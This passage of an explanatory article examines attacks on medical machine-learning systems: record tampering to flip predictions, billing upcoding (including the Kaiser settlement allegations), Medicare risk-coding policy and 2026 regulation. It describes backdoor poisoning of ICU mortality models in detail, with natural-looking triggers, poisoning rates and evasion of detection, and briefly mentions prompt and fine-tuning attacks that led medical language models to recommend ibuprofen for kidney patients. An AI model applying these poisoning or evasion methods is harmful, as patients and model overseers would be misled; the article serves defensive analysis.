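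Hashes would also be hard to use between organizations. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, reported that five vendors held about half of the US market for record systems and hundreds shared the rest. There was no universal way to verify that a message between two systems had arrived intact.

### Spread-out edits leave more log entries

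Record systems typically log who changed an entry and when, so an attacker who spreads a change across past visits usually leaves more logged edits than one who alters a single visit. In the toy model with six visits, equal changes at every visit were slightly harder for the per-visit test to catch than a single change, but they require six edits to closed visits instead of one.

Suppose staff review a random 5 percent of such edits and always recognize a false one. They would catch the single change 5 percent of the time, and at least one of the six changes 26 percent of the time. If the review and the statistical test work independently, the combined figures are:

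| | Single change | Equal changes at six visits |
|---|---|---|
| Per-visit test alone | 17% | 12% |
| Log review alone | 5% | 26% |
| Both | 21% | 35% |

A real reviewer wouldn't always recognize a false edit, but could do better than choosing at random. For example, six changes to visits from the past three years, all made from one login on one evening, would be odd regardless of the values entered.

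An attacker can avoid amending past entries by entering false data at each visit. If a doctor slightly alters one reading at every appointment, the log contains only ordinary data entry. But for a patient who comes every three months, six visits take 15 months. The attacker has to be involved in all of them, so this approach suits the patient's regular doctor much better than an intruder.

Copies of the record held elsewhere are another obstacle for an attacker. If someone deletes a diagnosis from a visit two years ago, the insurer still has the claim that listed it. To change the insurance histories that MedAttacker was tested on, an attacker would have to submit a corrected claim for each altered visit or get into the insurer's own database. These copies reveal a change only if someone compares them with the hospital's record, and a hospital has little reason to check old visits against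 old claims unless it already suspects tampering.

### Payment rewards favorable inputs

Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues point to financial incentives as the reason for concern. Insurers process billions of claims a year and increasingly use machine learning to decide which ones to pay. Doctors and hospitals supply the inputs and gain from a favorable output. Many already choose those inputs with the output in mind, so software that searches for the best combination of codes would automate what they already do.

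The paper's best example is an insurance claim on which every code is true. The Endocrine Society, a medical association, advised doctors not to bill for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers were likely to deny the claim. It recommended billing for the conditions that make up the syndrome, such as hypertension. Neither a detector that looks for altered records nor an auditor who compared the claim with the patient would find anything false.

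In *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper* (2019), Sam Finlayson describes current practice as mostly guesswork, in which billing staff try combinations of codes and see what gets paid, with no formal feedback on why a claim failed. This works like a slow black-box attack in which each query is a real claim and the answer is often just yes or no. Bao and colleagues' search needed about 7,000 numerical answers for a single patient. A billing company can't get that many for one patient, but it can learn general patterns from thousands of patients.

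In *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning*, Slee (2019) objects to treating such behavior as an attack. An attack changes a correct output to a wrong one, while a workaround changes a wrong output to a correct one. If nobody knows the correct answer for a particular patient, the same edit could be either. In Slee's example from Ontario, welfare caseworkers learned to enter clients' details so that the software's decisions matched their own judgment of what the clients needed. A doctor who words a record so that an insurer approves a necessary drug is doing much the same.

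Slee's claim that stored hashes would stop workarounds as well as attacks seems overstated, because a doctor who picks the favorable code at the visit creates a hash of the favorable version. But Slee is right that intent doesn't show in the data, so a detector can't use it to separate fraud from advocacy.

### Diagnoses added to old visits

In Medicare Advantage, the privately run part of US public insurance for older people, the government pays insurers more for people with higher risk scores. A model produces these scores by predicting each person's medical costs from diagnosis codes and other information. The formula is public, so an insurer can look up which diagnoses raise the score.

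In January 2026, affiliates of Kaiser Permanente, a large insurer and hospital group, agreed to pay 556 million dollars to settle a case about these codes. The Justice Department alleges in *Kaiser Permanente Affiliates Pay $556M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations* that, from 2009 to 2018, Kaiser searched patients' histories for diagnoses it hadn't submitted for payment, then pressed doctors to add them to the records of earlier visits, often months and sometimes more than a year later. Many of the added diagnoses allegedly had nothing to do with the visit. No court has found Kaiser liable.

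If the allegations are true, people altered the records of many past visits to raise the output of a prediction model. Their method was much cruder than LAVA or MedAttacker. The payment formula generally requires a diagnosis to appear only once a year, so they spread the changes over many patients and did not need to hide them by spreading them thinly over one patient's history.

The added codes were probably more plausible than MedAttacker's substitutes, since they came from the patient's own history. KFF Health News' *Kaiser Permanente To Pay $556 Million in Record Medicare Advantage Fraud Settlement* describes the allegation as billing for conditions that patients didn't have, but the government's complaint is partly about diagnoses that the doctor hadn't considered or addressed at the visit. Such a diagnosis can be true of the patient but false as a record of the visit, and a detector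 trained on plausible histories would probably accept it.

The addenda also show that a paper trail does little by itself. An addendum is by definition a visible, later change. According to the government, Kaiser's own compliance office found inappropriate addenda and some of its doctors objected, but the practice continued. Two former employees took the matter to court, the first in 2013, and will share $95 million of the settlement.

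Whistleblowers play a similar role in other fraud cases. The Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025* reports that whistleblower suits accounted for more than $5.3 billion of that total. The law encourages these suits by typically giving whistleblowers 15 to 30 percent of the recovery. Health care made up over $5.7 billion of the total, but this includes fraud involving drugs and unnecessary treatment, so it doesn't measure altered codes alone.

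### How much money follows the codes

The best official estimate of the effect of coding is in *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) by MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare. The report projects that the government will pay private plans $76 billion more in 2026 than the same people would cost in traditional Medicare. It attributes $22 billion of this to heavier coding, about 3.6 percent of the $615 billion the plans will receive. Most of the rest arises because people whose risk scores overstate their costs are more likely to join private plans.

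The 22 billion is not an estimate of fraud, because private plans also record real illnesses more thoroughly than doctors in traditional Medicare, who have less reason to list every diagnosis. MedPAC writes that it often can't separate the causes with the available data. The same problem arises when a detector is used on a single record.

The insurance industry disputes the size of the effect. Buck (2026), of the industry group Better Medicare Alliance, cites an analysis in which leaders of CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, put the coding difference at 1.5 to 2 percent. MedPAC projects a difference of about 10 percent before CMS applies its standard reduction to the scores, and about 4 percent after. MedPAC's estimate is therefore at least twice the one Buck cites, and at least five times as large if the one Buck cites is also from before the reduction.

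CMS phased in a new version of the risk formula from 2024 to 2026, partly to make payments less sensitive to differences in coding. MedPAC estimates that this lowered the excess in private plans' scores by 2.9 percentage points in each of the three years. This is rare evidence from outside a laboratory that changing a model's inputs can make its health predictions harder to inflate.

CMS has also begun to restrict where diagnoses can come from. Under the *2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Rate Announcement* (2026), a diagnosis that an insurer finds by reviewing charts will no longer raise the risk score unless it is linked to a specific visit. The rule makes an exception for people who switch insurers. CMS expects the change to reduce payments by 1.53 percent on average, or roughly 8 billion dollars. The change probably wouldn't have stopped the practice alleged at Kaiser, in which doctors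 attached the diagnoses to real visits.

Comparing different parts of the record can catch cruder fraud. *Fourteen years of manifestations and factors of health insurance fraud, 2006–2020*, a review of published cases, describes a patient who came for a tetanus booster. The bill listed an office visit for back pain, which the patient denied having, and the record contained no history or examination. In another case, a doctor billed for a comprehensive examination without recording even a blood pressure. MATCH, the detector that compares types of data, is meant to find contradictions like these.

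### Simpler ways to do harm

Anyone who can edit a record and wants to hurt the patient could delete a drug allergy, change a dose or remove a positive test result, all of which are easier than fooling a model. These edits require neither gradients nor thousands of queries, and they work even in hospitals that have no prediction model. Finlayson considers attacks meant to injure patients unlikely. He points out that researchers had known how to hack pacemakers for more than a decade, but few people seemed motivated to do it. When asked whether adversarial attacks are the biggest concern about machine learning in health care, he answers "Nowhere close!" and lists problems such as bias and models that fail on new groups of patients.

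A flipped prediction matters only if it changes what someone does. If a model wrongly rates a patient in intensive care as low risk, the nurses can still see that she is struggling to breathe. Doctors may dismiss a score that doesn't fit the patient in front of them, and hospitals already tolerate many accidental wrong predictions.

This argument is strong for a model that advises a doctor at the bedside, but much weaker where the model's output takes effect with little human review, as in the first round of claims decisions. No doctor at the insurance company can see the patient, and deleting an allergy wouldn't get a claim paid. The argument is also weaker for a model that screens thousands of outpatients and flags only the high-risk ones for a doctor. If an edit makes a patient look healthy, the chart may go unread.

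So the most realistic attacker is someone with a legitimate login and a financial motive, whose edits make patients look sicker or treatments look more justified. Most of the experiments don't represent this kind of attacker well. Sun and colleagues predicted death in intensive care, where it's hard to see who would profit from a changed score. MedAttacker comes closer because it used insurance claims, although the models it targeted predicted disease, not payment.

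### Poisoning needs a different kind of access

An attacker with access to the training data needs to know much less about the model. In *Machine Learning with Electronic Health Records is vulnerable to Backdoor Trigger Attacks*, Joe, Mehra and colleagues (2021) tested a backdoor attack on models that use data from 48 hours of intensive care to predict whether a patient will die. The attacker adds a fixed pattern, called a trigger, to some training records and changes the recorded outcome, for example from survival to death. The model learns to associate the trigger with death, so the attacker can later add it to any patient's record to get that prediction.

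Each record in the experiment had 17 measurements over 48 hours, or 816 values. To make the trigger look natural, Joe and colleagues drew a random series $t$ for each measurement from the way that measurement usually varies over time. They then scaled it using the Mahalanobis distance

$$d(t) = \sqrt{t^{\top} C^{-1} t}$$

where $C$ describes how much the measurement varies at each hour and how its hours move together. A change in body weight therefore counts as larger than an equally big change in blood pressure, because weight barely moves during a stay. They set the distance to 2 for every measurement, compared with an average of 6.9 for random noise.

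With less than 5 percent of the records poisoned, the attack succeeded 97 percent of the time on average across three kinds of model. Performance on clean records stayed about the same, so a developer running the usual tests would not notice the attack.

Unlike the evasion attacks on the same kind of data, this attack spreads its changes over the whole stay, which makes it hard to detect for anyone who doesn't know the trigger. The hospital, which doesn't, has only a sum-of-squares test. If the measurements were independent and no values were missing, the trigger would shift that test by only about 1.7 standard units. It would shift a test for the exact pattern, which the poisoned model has in effect learned, by $2\sqrt{17} \approx 8.2$.

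But using the backdoor would be laborious. Although about 57 percent of the values were missing and the attack doesn't change those, an attacker would still have to change around 350 measured values for each patient. In a live record, that could create around 350 log entries. Altering the copy that the model reads would be far more practical.

In a second study, *Exploiting Missing Value Patterns for a Backdoor Attack on Machine Learning Models*, Joe, Park and colleagues (2022) used the pattern of missing values as the trigger. Many models receive a second grid that marks which values were measured and which were filled in, and the attack exploits this grid. The attacker erases some readings and fills in others by the usual rule, which mostly repeats the previous value. A neural network trained on real records generates the pattern, so it resembles the gaps in ordinary data.

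On the simplest model, this attack reached a 98 percent success rate with 0.4 percent of the training data altered, or about 85 of roughly 21,000 stays. The earlier method needed 3 percent. The researchers note that the attack is hard to carry out on models that don't use the grid of missing values. They conclude that human inspectors would be very unlikely to notice the trigger, but they base this on a measure of similarity between patterns and didn't ask any inspectors.

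The three kinds of attack compare as follows:

| | Evasion | Backdoor, altered values | Backdoor, missing values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data to alter | None | Up to 5%, with outcomes | 0.4–2%, with outcomes |
| Changes to the patient's record | 5 codes or about 27 values | About 350 values | Readings erased and added throughout |
| Knowledge of the model | Gradients or many queries | None | Whether it uses missing values |

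Outcomes are the hardest part of a live record to falsify, because a patient who went home alive leaves bills, letters and later appointments. They are easier to change in a research copy, where they are one column in a table. Joe and colleagues consider an attacker who distributes a poisoned public dataset or runs the cloud service on which the model is trained. A hospital that trains on its own records would mainly have to worry about the people who prepare the data.

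Attackers can also target medical language models. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* describes attacks through a model's instructions and its additional training. Among other things, the manipulated models recommended ibuprofen for patients with kidney disease. Such attacks can leave the patient's record unchanged, in which case a detector that checks only records would miss them.

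Billing practices may also distort training data without an attacker. If doctors add diagnoses for payment and a developer trains a model on those records, the model learns from patients who appear sicker than they are. Nobody deliberately changes the outcomes, so there is no trigger, but the model's risk estimates may still be wrong.

### Have people altered records to fool a model?

According to Finlayson and colleagues, nobody had found a sophisticated adversarial attack in health care as of March 2019. Upcoding was already common, and the allegations against Kaiser concern a similar practice on a large scale. But neither practice involves an optimized search for small changes that flip a neural network's prediction.

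In 2024, a ransomware attack on Change Healthcare, a US company that processes claims, exposed the data of about 190 million people and delayed payments to hospitals and pharmacies. The attack showed that criminals can get into health systems on a huge scale, but not that they want to change diagnoses. Criminals who can read or lock a database also can't necessarily edit it unnoticed.

The lack of published cases is only weak evidence that these attacks are not happening. A successful evasion attack looks like an ordinary wrong prediction, whereas ransomware attackers announce themselves because they want to be paid. If hospitals recognized and reported one attack in a hundred, 300 attacks would still have about a 5 percent chance of producing no reports. The lack of reports is stronger evidence against large, visible campaigns than against a single insider who occasionally alters a record.

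### The rules in late 2026

The Security Rule under HIPAA, the US law on health data, requires hospitals, insurers and their contractors to log and examine activity in systems that hold electronic patient data, and to protect the data from improper alteration. It doesn't require a test for small, coordinated changes or specify how often staff must review the logs. In January 2025, the US health department proposed stricter and more specific security requirements.

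The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. Since 2023, makers of devices that can connect to the internet have had to give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing security flaws. The agency's cybersecurity guidance, revised in June 2025, also recommends controls on who can use a device, checks on the integrity of its data, and logs of security events. A draft guidance on devices with AI, from January 2025, lists data poisoning and inputs designed to deceive a model as threats. These rules don't cover insurers' claims models, which aren't medical devices, even though the motive to alter records is strongest in insurance claims.

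Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, addresses the problem most directly. It requires high-risk AI systems to have appropriate protection against poisoned training data and inputs designed to make the model err. It doesn't set a maximum success rate for attacks or require a particular detector.

These obligations don't apply yet. An amending law, which the law firm Cooley identifies as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on July 27, 2026, six days before many of the high-risk rules were due to start. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, stand-alone high-risk systems, including some that control access to essential services, now have until December 2, 2027, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices has until August 2, 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026,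 also gives 2028 as the year the law is expected to take full effect.

Even then, Article 15 may be a poor fit for the most likely attacker. Its general security requirement concerns "unauthorised third parties" who exploit a system's vulnerabilities. A doctor who adds a doubtful diagnosis to last year's visit is authorized to use the record, and the software is working as intended. Billing and documentation rules address that conduct more directly than AI rules do.
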